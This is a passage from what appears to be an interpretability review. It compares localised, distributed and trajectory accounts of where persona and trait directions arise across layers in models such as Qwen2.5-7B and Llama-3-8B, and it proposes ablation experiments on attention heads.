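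The evidence for the localised account is strongest in Qwen2.5-7B. *PERSONA*'s sweep of that model used different traits and a different test, yet its scores jumped between layers 15 and 20, where Izawa and colleagues saw the persona direction turn. The scores dropped again at layer 25, but the direction stays stable through the final layer, so the drop can't mean that the trait was absent. A layer sweep finds where steering still has enough layers left to change the text, which need not be where the trait begins.

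Similar vectors in neighbouring layers are as compatible with a single source as with the distributed account. Once one layer has written the trait into the residual stream, every layer above carries it, and their vectors will point in similar directions. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured their near-interchangeable vectors at layers 13 to 19 of Llama-3-8B, and almost all of those layers lie at or above the turning point that Izawa and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Better evidence for the distributed account is that steering the attention output worked at six layers in Gemma-3-12B, because those vectors contain only what each sublayer adds. Removing heads in one layer at a time would show whether all six layers are needed or any one is enough.

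The position experiments bear on the trajectory account, which concerns time rather than depth and so is compatible with either of the other accounts. Refusals that continue after one steered token fit it well. The evidence is weaker for style traits, and the heads that Izawa and colleagues found could instead retrieve the trait again for every word. Their ablation can't separate these possibilities because it silenced the heads at every token of the prompt and answer.

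Silencing the heads only after the first 50 words would help show whether the model needs them for the whole answer. If a humorous answer stayed humorous, the earlier words or the cache would be sustaining the trait. If it turned serious, the model would need the heads throughout, and steering that stopped after the opening would need another way to sustain the trait.
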